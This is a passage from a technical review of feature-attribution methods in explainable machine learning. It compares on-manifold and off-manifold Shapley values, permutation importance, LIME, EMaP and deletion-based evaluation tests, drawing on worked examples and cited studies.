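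Taufiq and colleagues' method, ManifoldShap, corrects only the first. In its simplest form, it copies withheld features from random data points and discards any splices that fall off the manifold. For the hospital it would discard nothing, so the value of treatment would stay at −1.9 points. For the equal-features models, with a little noise, it would keep only inputs where x₂ is close to x₁, and both models would get about (1, 1). Taufiq and colleagues designed it to be less sensitive than on-manifold values to correlations among features, but these examples suggest this advantage disappears when the manifold is very thin.

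### Pixels

With more features, splices become more frequent and harder to recognise. Frye and colleagues trained a network on black-and-white versions of the MNIST digits and explained its outputs pixel by pixel. The on-manifold explanations clearly showed the pen strokes and a few important regions next to them, such as a gap that would be closed in a different digit. The off-manifold explanations were fainter and more spread out.

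They traced this to the number of known pixels. Off the manifold, a pixel made much difference only when nearly all the others were known, because with fewer known, the input was a jumble of two digits and the network's output was not very informative. On the manifold, a pixel could make much difference with far fewer of the others known.

A numerical comparison supports the same conclusion. If v(S) is a good estimate of the model's output from partial information, it should be close to the output for the complete image. The mean squared error was 0.0448 for splicing and 0.0121 for a network that Frye and colleagues trained to estimate v_on. This measure favours v_on by construction, since a conditional average is the estimate with the smallest mean squared error. But the size of the gap shows how much the model's output for a splice of two digits differs from its output for either digit.

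### When an explanation is informative

People often use an explanation of one prediction to draw conclusions about others. For example, a rejected applicant who sees that savings had a large negative Shapley value may conclude that the model would approve a similar person with more savings. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, study when such conclusions can follow from an explanation at all.

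The definition begins with a class of functions that the model might belong to, such as all decision trees. Seeing the prediction f(x₀) rules out every function in the class with a different output at x₀. Seeing the explanation as well rules out every remaining function that would have a different explanation there. The explanation is *informative* if this second step narrows down the model's possible outputs on real data. More precisely, when we draw a sample of n data points, there must be a positive probability that some function fitting the prediction gives a combination of outputs on the sample that no function fitting both the prediction and the explanation can give.

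This is a weak requirement. An explanation counts as informative even if it restricts the model's outputs only slightly, in a tiny part of the population. An explanation that fails the requirement gives no certain knowledge about the model's outputs on any finite sample.

Günther and colleagues apply the definition to off-manifold Shapley values of *grid functions*. A grid function is defined on a square, or its equivalent in more dimensions, that is divided into equal cells, and it has a constant value between −1 and 1 in each cell. Günther and colleagues prove that the Shapley values are informative if the data can fall anywhere in the square. The Shapley values add up to f(x₀) minus the average output, so the average can be calculated from them and f(x₀). With enough data points, there is a positive chance that every cell contains at least one. The outputs at these points then determine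 the whole function, including its average. Some functions that fit the prediction have a different average, so the explanation rules out their outputs on this sample.

The result changes if all the data lie evenly along the diagonal of the square, where the two features are equal. For grid functions whose average output on the data is zero, Günther and colleagues prove that off-manifold Shapley values are completely uninformative. A three-by-three grid is enough to see why. Let a be the output in the cell of x₀, and let b and c be the outputs in the other two diagonal cells, so that a + b + c = 0. Let p and q be the outputs in the other cells of x₀'s column, and r and s the outputs in the other cells of its row. The Shapley values are

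φ₁ = a/2 + (p + q − r − s)/6 and φ₂ = a/2 − (p + q − r − s)/6.

We already know a, because it is the prediction. The explanation adds only the value of p + q − r − s, which concerns four cells that contain no data. It doesn't restrict b or c, the outputs for the other real inputs.

The general proof combines the true model f with any other function g in the class that has the same output at x₀. A third function is defined to equal g in the diagonal cells and f everywhere else. It has the same outputs as g on all the data, but its Shapley values at x₀ are those of f, because apart from the known prediction and the zero average they depend only on off-diagonal cells. The explanation therefore cannot rule out g's outputs on any sample. Identical explanations can come with different outputs on the data, which is the reverse of what happened with models A and B.

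Without the condition that the average output on the data is zero, off-manifold Shapley values would give that average, which is information about real inputs. The theorem therefore shows only that, for data on a diagonal, everything these values contain beyond the average is about inputs that do not occur.

On-manifold values would do no better in this case. Since each feature determines the other, v({1}) and v({2}) both equal a, so the two Shapley values are always a/2, which anyone can work out from the prediction alone. On-manifold values don't depend on the empty cells, but when two features are identical, there is nothing to learn about how their contributions differ on real data.

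Günther and colleagues prove that off-manifold Shapley values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, even if the data can fall anywhere rather than only on a thin manifold. At any x₀, these values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with x₀. A deep enough tree can match those quantities and still have any outputs at a finite sample of points that share none. The Shapley values become informative if we know a limit on the tree's depth.

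### Shapley values in practice

Off-manifold values remain the usual choice, partly because copying features from random rows is easy. For tree models, the SHAP library has an "interventional" option, which is off-manifold, and a "tree_path_dependent" option, which fills in withheld features using the number of training examples that followed each branch. The second option partly accounts for the data, but in the drug experiment, Frye and colleagues found its results close to the off-manifold ones. Gnasso (2026) reports in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* that recent releases of widely used tools default to the marginal value function. Gnasso prefers the conditional one for finding which features carry information in the population, but considers the choice unsettled in general.

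The quality of on-manifold Shapley values depends on the model they require of how the features are related. Papillon, Cornelis and Miolane tested this in *MotionBench-XAI* (2026), using artificial recordings of moving bodies and similar data for which they could compute both on-manifold and off-manifold values exactly. They scored each method against the exact values for its own value function. Filling in features with a generative model improved the explanations only when that model's conditional distributions were accurate.

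They also found that the choice of how to group features before dividing the credit mattered more. A single Shapley value can cover all the measurements of one joint, for example, or all the measurements in one period of time. Miroshnikov and colleagues give a theoretical reason to group dependent features. If the groups are independent and we withhold or reveal each group as a whole, the marginal and conditional value functions are equal. In the equal-features example, x₁ and x₂ would form one group with a Shapley value of 2 for both A and B, with either method. But we would no longer get separate values for x₁ and x₂.

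It is less clear how much the choice of value function matters to the people who read the explanations. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compared eight kinds of Shapley value that differed only in how they filled in withheld features, including marginal and conditional versions. The 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases with one of these explanations or none. None of the eight improved the participants' accuracy, but the explanations consistently increased their confidence.

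## Explanations that shuffle or delete features

Shapley values can take thousands of model runs to explain a single prediction. A faster way to find out which features a model relies on is to shuffle the values of one feature and see how much worse the predictions get. Leo Breiman proposed this for random forests in 2001, and it works for any model. But like off-manifold Shapley values, it runs the model on splices.

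### Permutation importance

The permutation importance of a feature is the increase in a model's average error on labelled data when we shuffle that feature's column. Each shuffled row has another row's value for that feature but keeps its own label and other values. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a dataset that records gender and pregnancy, where shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

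In the equal-features example, suppose the shuffle gives the row (3, 3) a new first value of −1. The row becomes (−1, 3) and keeps its label of 6, although this input has no true label. Model A, with weights (1.6, 0.4), outputs −0.4, a squared error of 40.96. Model B, with weights (0.5, 1.5), outputs 4, a squared error of only 4. For a linear model fitted by least squares, Hooker and Mentch show that shuffling feature i raises the mean squared error on average by

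2wᵢ² · Var(xᵢ),

where wᵢ is the feature's weight. The factor of 2 arises because the difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of one draw. If the variance is 1, the results are as follows.

| Shuffled feature | Rise in A's error | Rise in B's error |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 5.12 | 0.50 |
| x₂ | 0.32 | 4.50 |

An analyst would conclude that A relies almost entirely on x₁ and B on x₂. This is a fair description of the two formulas, but the models give identical outputs on all real data. If we shuffle both columns together, so that each row gets a matching pair of values from another row, the error rises by 8 for both models.

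### Why correlated features look important

Hooker and Mentch tested permutation importance on data for which they knew the right answer. They drew ten features between 0 and 1 and computed the label as

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0·x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀,

plus a little noise. In one version of the data all the features were independent, and in another x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9. They trained a random forest, a small neural network and a linear model on 2,000 examples, and repeated this 50 times.

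When the features were independent, all three kinds of model ranked them correctly. With the correlation, the linear models still did, but the forests and networks ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, which have the same coefficient, and often above x₉, which has a larger one.

A simpler example shows the cause. Here y is x₁ plus noise, and x₂ has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁ but no effect on y. The data lie near the diagonal of a square, while the shuffled rows spread over the whole square, including two empty corners. A decision tree divides the square into boxes and outputs the average label of the training examples in each box, so a box that covers an empty corner must also reach data near the diagonal. For the point (0.9, 0.1), some trees use a box that extends up to examples near (0.9, 0.9), and correctly output about 0.9. Others use one that extends sideways to examples near (0.1,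 0.1), and output about 0.1. The forest averages its trees, so its output in the corner depends on x₂, which makes x₂ appear to matter.

This does not explain why x₁ and x₂ both gained importance in the larger simulation, where their effects were equal. Hooker and Mentch add that two correlated features carry a strong joint signal, so trees split on one or the other more often. Neural networks had a different problem. The predictions of a hundred networks trained on the simpler data varied much more in the empty corners than near the diagonal, which also raises the error on shuffled rows.

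The linear models did well because the true relationship was linear and x₁ and x₂ differed enough to determine both weights. When two features are exactly equal, as they are for A and B, a linear model is no safer than a forest.

### Conditional permutation and refitting

Hooker and Mentch recommend two remedies. Conditional permutation draws the feature's new value from its distribution given the other features in the row, so the new row is realistic. Refitting trains a second model without the feature, or with its column shuffled in the training data, and compares the two models' errors. In their simulations, these measures ranked the features in the same order. The remedies require at least one more model, which is why the 2021 version of the paper, with Zhou as a third author, has "no free variable importance" in its title.

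For linear models, conditional permutation gives about 2wᵢ² times the part of the feature's variance that the other features can't predict, and dropping the feature and refitting gives half of that. In the equal-features example, both measures are zero for both features in both models. A and B now get the same explanation, but it assigns no importance to either feature, although together they determine the label. For such cases, Hooker and Mentch advise removing pairs of features and refitting. Removing both x₁ and x₂ raises the error from 0 to 4.

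The choice of measure also matters on real data. Hooker and Mentch trained a random forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high when they shuffled it without refitting, but low when they refitted the forest. One likely reason is that the dataset also records how warm it feels, so a new forest can predict almost as well without the measured temperature. The original forest may therefore rely heavily on temperature despite the low rank.

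### Restricted shuffles

Conditional permutation requires a model of how the features depend on each other. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, propose a fairly simple one. They convert each value to a normal score, which is the value with the same rank in a standard bell curve. They then predict the chosen feature's score from the other features' scores and shuffle the prediction errors among the rows. Finally, they add the shuffled errors to the predictions and convert the results to the original scale. The new values can't fall outside the feature's observed range, and if the scores jointly follow a multidimensional bell curve, the new rows have exactly the same distribution as real ones.

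In another strategy, Borgonovo and colleagues use knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features that have the same joint distribution as the originals but are made without using the labels. They generate them from the normal scores and convert them back in the same way.

Borgonovo and colleagues tested both strategies on Hooker and Mentch's ten features, but judged a feature's importance by what it adds to the other nine. Hooker and Mentch had judged importance by the coefficients, so x₁ should tie with x₃. When x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.9, each predicts most of the other, so under the new standard the true importance of x₁ is only 0.0332, compared with 0.1756 for x₃ and 0.0438 for x₇, whose coefficient is half that of x₁.

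By this standard, unrestricted shuffling greatly overrated x₁ and x₂ for all three kinds of model, especially random forests. With either restricted strategy, the estimates for linear models and neural networks nearly matched the true values. The estimates for forests varied more, perhaps partly because the forests fitted the data less well. This was a favourable test, since the simulated features satisfy the bell-curve assumption exactly.

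The strategies gave very different results on a dataset of 506 Boston house prices. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression that also included products of pairs of features, and it predicted prices in the test data well. Unrestricted shuffling gave ZN, the share of land zoned for large lots, an importance of about 220. The variance of the prices is about 84, so the shuffle made the model far worse than always guessing the average price. The importance of ZN fell to 0.72 when they shuffled the prediction errors, but only to 54 with knockoffs. Both methods estimate the same quantity, so at least one of these figures must be badly wrong.

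Shapley values for the same regression were even stranger. For a house worth $8,800, with a predicted price of $6,000, the Shapley value of the property tax rate was $448,000. For one of the splices in the calculation, the model predicted a price of −$1 million. The random forest was much less affected, as expected, since it can only output averages of prices it has seen.

### Partial dependence and accumulated local effects

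Partial dependence plots overwrite one feature in every row and average the outputs, so they use the same kind of splice. If t averages zero, the plot for x₁ is a line with slope 1.6 for model A and 0.5 for model B. Some analysts draw a separate curve for each row instead of the average. Hooker and Mentch found that these curves follow the true relationship fairly well where data are nearby, but can be very wrong elsewhere. Cutting off the unsupported parts of the curves and averaging the rest doesn't fix this, because different rows remain at different points along the plot, and the average can then include the effects of other features.

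Accumulated local effects, a method by Apley and Zhu, avoids most of the splices that are far from real data. The method divides the feature's range into short intervals. For each row, it sets the feature to the lower end and then the upper end of the row's interval, and takes the difference between the model's two outputs. It averages these differences within each interval and adds up the averages from the lowest interval to the highest. If the intervals are 0.1 wide, no query is more than 0.1 away from a real row.

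These queries are close to the manifold but usually not on it. In the equal-features example, moving x₁ by 0.1 while holding x₂ fixed changes A's output by 0.16 and B's by 0.05, so the accumulated curves have slopes of 1.6 and 0.5, as before. Short steps prevent a model from extrapolating far, but its output still depends on weights that the data don't determine. Borgonovo and colleagues also built two importance scores from these local differences, and neither recovered the true values for the correlated features. One gave a wrong ranking, and the other rated x₁ and x₂ as if they were independent.

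### LIME and EMaP

LIME, a widely used method for explaining single predictions, also works near a real input. It generates random variations of the input, runs the model on them, and fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to variations closer to the input. The coefficients of this linear model are the explanation. LIME may create the variations by adding noise or by setting features to zero, depending on the data. Sarpong and Commey treat this choice as an assumption that studies should report, because it determines what counts as the input's neighbourhood.

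LIME adds independent noise to each feature, which almost always moves an input off a thin manifold, although Hooker and Mentch list LIME among the methods that don't suffer from extrapolation. A classifier can learn to recognise LIME's variations, so a company could use a biased model for real inputs and a harmless one whenever it detects LIME.

*EMaP* (Vu, Mai and Thai, 2025) instead generates variations by moving points at right angles to an estimate of the manifold. It first learns a map from the input space to two or three dimensions. It then fits a flat approximation to the manifold around the input and around a few data points from each class. Finally, it adds random noise to these points and removes the part of the noise that runs along the approximation.

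They argue that short steps at right angles to the manifold hardly change the distances between data points, while steps along it can distort its shape. For example, if the data form a letter C, steps along it can close the gap and turn it into a ring. They also point out that variations confined to the manifold cannot determine a linear explanation. On the line x₁ = x₂, any weights that add up to 2 fit A's outputs equally well. With EMaP's variations, LIME would recover (1.6, 0.4) for A and (0.5, 1.5) for B, so EMaP does not make the two explanations agree either.

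EMaP improved on LIME in most of Vu and colleagues' tests. On four sets of product reviews, where they knew which words a simple classifier used, LIME identified those words more accurately with EMaP's variations. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, EMaP's explanations predicted the effect of small changes to the image better than the other methods that use only a model's outputs. Classifiers that easily recognised queries from LIME and SHAP were much worse at recognising EMaP's. After about four minutes of preparation, EMaP took about 1.3 to 1.5 seconds per explanation, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 for LIME.

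It is less clear that the right angles cause the improvement. Even the lowest estimates of MNIST's intrinsic dimension are well above the two or three that EMaP assumes. Removing three directions from random noise in 784 dimensions reduces its squared length by less than half a percent, so the noise hardly changes. The improvement may come mainly from starting at several data points and measuring closeness on the low-dimensional map.

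### Deletion tests

To check whether an explanation is right, researchers working with images usually use a deletion test. They replace the pixels that the explanation ranks highest with black, grey or noise, a few at a time, and record how fast the model's confidence falls. They treat a faster fall as a sign of a better explanation. An insertion test starts from a blank image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first.

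The confidence may fall because the model has lost information or because the damaged picture is unlike anything in its training data. It may also stay high for no good reason. Experiments in *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) show that a classifier can be highly confident about black inputs with no content.

The test is also biased towards some explanations. Suppose we explain A's output of 2 at (1, 1) and delete features by setting them to 0. Deleting x₁ lowers the output to 0.4, while deleting x₂ lowers it only to 1.6, so an explanation scores best if it ranks x₁ first, as A's off-manifold Shapley values do. The on-manifold values are equal, (1, 1), so they rank neither feature first. A deletion test can't settle which kind of Shapley value is better, because the test itself relies on off-manifold outputs.

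### Retraining after removal

Sara Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of the fall in accuracy comes from the input being unusual. (Giles Hooker wrote the permutation study.) They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour. The accuracy of an ordinary classifier fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new classifiers trained on such pictures reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still there but the original classifier couldn't use it.

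The solution, called ROAR (remove and retrain), deletes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test picture, trains new networks on the altered training pictures, and measures their accuracy on the altered test pictures. Three common gradient-based methods did no better than a random ranking on this test, although all three had seemed to work without retraining.

Retraining tests a new model rather than the one being explained, and the new model can switch to features that the old one ignored. For example, the model 2x₁ uses only x₁. If we delete x₁ and retrain, the new model uses x₂ and loses no accuracy, so a correct explanation appears to be wrong. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant features are gone, so they test several levels of removal.

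The pattern of deleted pixels can also reveal the answer. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right. A good explanation marks the object, so after deletion a new model can get the answer from the position of the grey patch. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the outlines of the deleted regions. Its accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for full pictures.

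Their alternative, ROAD, replaces each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the deleted region hard to detect. When deleted pixels were filled with a fixed colour instead, deleting the most important pixels first and deleting the least important first gave unrelated rankings of eight explanation methods, with a rank correlation of about zero. ROAD raised the correlation to about 0.6. It also made the rankings with and without retraining similar, so Rong and colleagues skip retraining, which cuts computing time by about 99%.

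### Removing words

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, object to the usual argument for retraining. They say that if a particular trained model's confidence falls when we replace some features, we know that the replacement caused the fall. They object instead that people expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from data, while outputs for unfamiliar inputs depend heavily on the random seed and on choices made before training. For example, if a classifier was trained only on single words, its output for a special "mask" token reflects nothing it learned from the data, yet every explanation that masks the word uses that output.

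Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from the inputs of two language models, BERT and RoBERTa. Masking words, or making the model's attention skip them, reduced accuracy least. Filling the gaps with plausible words from another language model often left accuracy more than 10 percentage points lower than the best method did. They treat lower accuracy as a sign of more unusual inputs, but this result casts some doubt on that measure, since a plausible new word can change a sentence's meaning while leaving it normal.

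Their remedy is to train the model from the start on both complete texts and copies with most of the words removed at random. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by 0.7 percentage points and raised it on incomplete ones by up to 22.9 points. Many explanations also scored worse on these models. Hase and colleagues think explanations score better on ordinary models because it is easier to find strange inputs that push those models' confidence to 0 or 1. Unlike ROAR, this approach tests the same model that people will use, but the developer has to adopt it before training.

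### Newer tests

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) apply a similar idea to an existing model in *F-Fidelity*. They fine-tune a copy of the model once on inputs with random parts missing, and then never delete a larger share of an input than was missing in fine-tuning. Because the missing parts are random, they don't reveal the label. To check their test, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of random error to good explanations, so they knew the correct ranking. Their test recovered this ranking better than earlier tests did, while plain deletion sometimes rated random explanations above good ones. The fine-tuned copy still differs from the original model, though probably less than a network trained from scratch would.

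*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) keeps the original model and tests different replacements for the deleted pixels. The deletion test ranked explanation methods in very different orders depending on which of 11 kinds of filling was used. Insertion tests gave more stable rankings, but about 80% of their score came from pictures far from the training data. The fillings that removed the most information also produced the strangest pictures.

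Realistic filling, however, can put back the feature that was deleted. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If we delete the snow and an image generator fills in the background, it will paint more snow, and the classifier will remain confident. Picard and colleagues instead construct a filling image for each model that reduces the activations just before the model's last layer to zero. This gave a better balance between removing information and staying close to the training data. But they measure closeness by the model's own activations, so the pictures needn't look realistic to a person.

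*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) generates a new version of the input without the content in question, and compares the effect with that of deleting the same amount at random. Other recent work adds ROAD to the standard tests, as *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) does for images. Plain deletion is still common, as in *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026). *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) requires explanations to be based on the data distribution, but scores them by replacing features with random numbers from a bell curve.

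## Whether an explanation should query the model off the manifold

In the equal-features example, the model 2x₁ has off-manifold Shapley values of (2, 0) and on-manifold values of (1, 1) at the point (1, 1). The on-manifold values assign half the credit to x₂, which has no effect on the output. Researchers disagree about whether this is a mistake. Those who think it is want an explanation to describe the function f, which means running f on splices, while the others want it to describe how f behaves on real cases.

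### Inputs as causes

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues for off-manifold queries on causal grounds. It distinguishes a feature of the real world from the number entered into the model. A person's salary may affect their savings, and both may depend on age. But in the model's input, the number in the salary field has no effect on the number in the savings field. Both affect only the output, so we can change one, leave the other alone, and see how the output changes.

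In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, do(X_S = x_S) means that we set the inputs in S to the values x_S instead of observing that they have those values. Setting them gives no information about the remaining inputs, which keep their usual joint distribution, so

E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ].

The right-hand side is the off-manifold value function. For the model 2x₁, observing that x₂ = 1 raises the expected output from 0 to 2, because x₁ must then also be 1, whereas setting x₂ to 1 leaves the expected output at 0. The creators of SHAP defined their values with the conditional average and used the off-manifold average as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the off-manifold average is the right quantity, and that attempts to improve the approximation are misguided.

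Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, turn the same complaint into a requirement called Dummy: a feature that cannot change f's output must get zero credit. Shapley's rule gives zero credit to a feature that never changes v, but revealing x₂ can change v_on even if f ignores x₂, because x₂ carries information about x₁. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that in fairness reviews, a feature that a developer has deliberately kept out of a model might still get a lot of credit.

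Sundararajan and Najmi applied the on-manifold method to a linear model that predicts the progression of diabetes from ten features. Training on data from 442 patients gave seven of the features a weight of zero, but the method gave these seven credit anyway. The amounts also depended on how they estimated the conditional averages. If a patient shares no exact value with anyone else in the data, the only matching data point is the patient, and all ten features get equal credit whatever the model is. Averaging over patients with similar values avoids this, but the credit then depends on how similar the values must be.

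Sundararajan and Najmi prefer a method that fills in withheld features from a single reference input x′, so that v(S) = f(x_S, x′_R). They prove that no other method satisfies Dummy together with a few other properties. They acknowledge that the method can query the model on unrealistic inputs, such as photographs with some pixels turned black.

### Objections to off-manifold queries

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, instead want v(S) to be close to the model's output for a particular case when we know only the features in S, so it should reflect how those features are related to the others. Suppose a model predicts car crashes, and we know only that a driver is 18. The off-manifold method fills in years of experience from drivers of all ages, so it runs the model on some 18-year-olds with thirty years of driving experience.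 Aas and colleagues warn that the resulting explanations may be very wrong, even for a linear model.

Both groups tested their preferred values against a correct answer, but they defined it differently, and neither definition could have favoured the other side. Janzing and colleagues used linear models, including some fitted to motion data from smartphones, and took a feature's correct credit to be its weight times the distance of its value from the average. That is the off-manifold Shapley value of any linear model, so the off-manifold method could only be wrong through sampling error. Aas and colleagues measured accuracy by closeness to the exact conditional values.

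A more basic objection is that splicing does not isolate what a model depends on. Frye and colleagues argue that it is not a controlled study, because it runs the model on inputs where its training gives no reason to trust it, which they call a garbage-in-garbage-out problem. The objection has little force for a linear model, since changing x₁ by one unit has the same effect everywhere. But a neural network may respond quite differently to x₁ near the data than on spliced inputs, and the off-manifold value mixes the two responses.

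Later work on conditional Shapley values repeats these points. *shapr* (2025), which presents software for computing these values, holds that a model's output for an implausible combination of features has little practical relevance. *InstaSHAP* (2025) objects that off-manifold values overemphasize a model's algebraic form. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) mentions an argument that only the conditional approach is consistent with the axioms of probability. This is a good argument if v(S) is meant to be an expectation given what we know, but Janzing and colleagues reject that premise. According to *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the conditional form has become standard, although Gnasso found that widely used tools still default to the marginal one.

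Freiesleben and König put "Extrapolating to Stay True to the Model" eighth in their list of misconceptions about explanation research. They object to probing a model only where it has seen no data. They compare this to asking a five-year-old about algebraic topology, which may produce an answer but not a helpful one. They make an exception for debugging and robustness checks.

### Loans and leukaemia

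In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues use two cases to argue that neither method is right in general and that the choice should depend on the application. They call off-manifold values "true to the model" and on-manifold values "true to the data". These labels are a little misleading, because on-manifold values also come from the model's real outputs, but only its outputs for realistic inputs.

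In the first, a bank's applicants want to know what to change to get a loan. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on LendingClub data to predict default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and set up to ten of the top-ranked features to their averages, one after another. The predicted log odds of default fell much further with the off-manifold ranking than with the on-manifold one.

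This result follows from arithmetic, because the log odds in a logistic regression are linear in the features. The off-manifold value of feature i is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where βᵢ is its weight and μᵢ its average, and setting the feature to its average changes the log odds by exactly this amount. The experiment also measures only the effect of editing the model's inputs. The features included age, which no applicant can change, and a real change to one feature would often alter others.

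In the second case, from biology, Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They simulated a drug response by adding up the activity of 40 randomly chosen genes, plus some noise. They then fitted a Lasso model, a linear regression that tends to keep one of several correlated features and give the others zero weight. At every cutoff, the top of the on-manifold ranking included more of the 40 genes than the top of the off-manifold ranking.

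If the Lasso keeps the wrong gene from a correlated pair, the off-manifold method gives the right gene zero attribution, while the on-manifold method gives it some. But the on-manifold method also gives some attribution to genes that are merely correlated with the right ones. A biologist who wants candidates for further experiments may accept that, but the attribution values are not evidence that a particular gene causes the response.

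A different model can provide the same benefit without on-manifold values. Chen and colleagues also fitted an Elastic Net, a linear regression that spreads weight over correlated features. Its off-manifold values recovered more of the 40 genes than the Lasso's, and worked about as well as the Lasso's on-manifold values. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while preparing the on-manifold calculation took six hours on a laptop.

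### Recourse, audits and unfamiliar inputs

Chen and colleagues think being true to the model is best for most applications, while Freiesleben and König think most purposes call for staying on the manifold. Claims about most purposes are hard to assess, so it is more useful to consider particular ones.

For recourse, which means advice on how to get a different decision, both kinds of value can mislead. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are a person's salary as entered on two forms. A raise of one unit changes both entries and increases the output by 2, whether the model is A, B or 2x₁. Model A's off-manifold values at (1, 1) are (1.6, 0.4), so someone who looked only at the first form would underestimate the effect of a raise. The on-manifold values, which are both 1, have the same problem. We need to know which features a person's action would change, and we can't learn that from the model or from the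 correlations in the data. Taufiq and colleagues mention a version of Shapley values by Heskes and colleagues that accounts for how real-world features affect each other, but it requires a causal model of those features.

Some features, such as age, can't change, so they are useless for recourse. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest choosing a reference input that matches the applicant on these features, which then get no credit. Freiesleben and König point out that the right choice is different for an applicant who wants to contest the decision. A decision based on age, for example, may be grounds for a complaint.

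An auditor may want to know whether a model's formula uses a person's sex, or whether its predictions depend on sex in practice. These questions can have different answers. If one of the manifold's constraints lets us calculate sex from the other features, we can replace sex in the formula with that calculation. The new model gives the same output for every real person, but its off-manifold Shapley value for sex is zero.

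Frye and colleagues produced something close to this with census data. They trained a network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The two versions made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. The off-manifold importance of sex fell to zero, but the on-manifold explanations of the two versions were similar. An auditor who relied on the off-manifold values would wrongly conclude that the further training had solved the problem, when it had only hidden it.

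On-manifold values can also give credit to sex in a model that uses only working hours, if men and women tend to work different hours. They can even give credit to a feature that is not an input. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index to the list of features to explain, it received credit, and the original four features received less. If we recorded a third copy of t in the equal-features example, each copy would get 2/3, although no model takes the third as an input. Chen and colleagues see this as a way to detect bias, since it can reveal that a model relies on stand-ins for a feature its developers excluded. But the credit doesn't show whether the model has a good reason to use the stand-in, and an analyst can dilute the credit of any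 feature by listing others that resemble it.

Debugging is a better reason to leave the manifold. In the equal-features example, models with weights (−10, 12) and (1, 1) have identical on-manifold explanations. Their off-manifold values at (1, 1) are (−10, 12) and (1, 1), from which a developer would see that the first model computes its output from two large terms that nearly cancel. If the features are readings from two thermometers, and the second thermometer fails and reads 0 when the temperature is 1, the correct output is 2, but the first model outputs −10 and the second model outputs 1.

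The same information matters for safety when a model may receive unfamiliar inputs. But those inputs are rarely random combinations of values from different data points. A broken thermometer, for example, reads 0 rather than the temperature from some other day. A developer who can foresee a failure learns more by running the model on inputs with that failure. Those inputs also have true labels to compare with the model's outputs. Off-manifold Shapley values are more useful as a broad check for failures that nobody has thought of.

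When the goal is to learn about the world, the leukaemia case favours on-manifold values or a model that spreads its weights. Splices are of little use for this because they don't correspond to anything in the world. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and that researchers should report their choice of value function along with their results.

Chen and colleagues suggest that we may be able to avoid the choice by rewriting the model in terms of independent underlying factors, because the two methods agree on those. In the equal-features example, we can replace x₁ and x₂ with their average t and half their difference s. Every model that fits the data then has the form 2t + (w₁ − w₂)s. Since s is 0 in every data point, copying it from another row changes nothing, and at (1, 1) both methods give t a credit of 2 and s a credit of 0. This explanation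 is the same for all the models and uses only points on the manifold, but it doesn't show which of the two original inputs a model uses. The approach also requires knowing the underlying factors, which nobody does for photographs.

### Interventions within a region

ManifoldShap, the method by Taufiq and colleagues that discards off-manifold splices, is a compromise between the two positions. Its value function is

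v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z ],

where Z is the region in which we care about the model's behaviour. If we treat the inputs as Janzing and colleagues do, this equals

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) · 1_Z(x_S, X_R) ] / P( (x_S, X_R) ∈ Z ),

where 1_Z is 1 for points in Z and 0 for all others. In practice, a classifier trained to recognise realistic inputs takes the place of 1_Z. Taufiq and colleagues suggest two general choices of Z: all points where the density of the data exceeds a threshold ε, or the smallest region that contains a given share of the probability, such as 99.9%.

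Because v(S) is an average of outputs inside Z, if two models differ by at most δ everywhere in Z, their values of v(S) also differ by at most δ, however much the models disagree outside Z.

In return, ManifoldShap loses the Dummy property, since even the model 2x₁, which ignores x₂, gets attributions of about (1, 1) on slightly noisy data. Lowering ε enlarges Z and moves the values towards the off-manifold ones, but makes them less robust. The denominator must also be positive. If the two features are continuous and exactly equal, a random splice falls on the diagonal with probability zero, so Z has to be thicker than the manifold.

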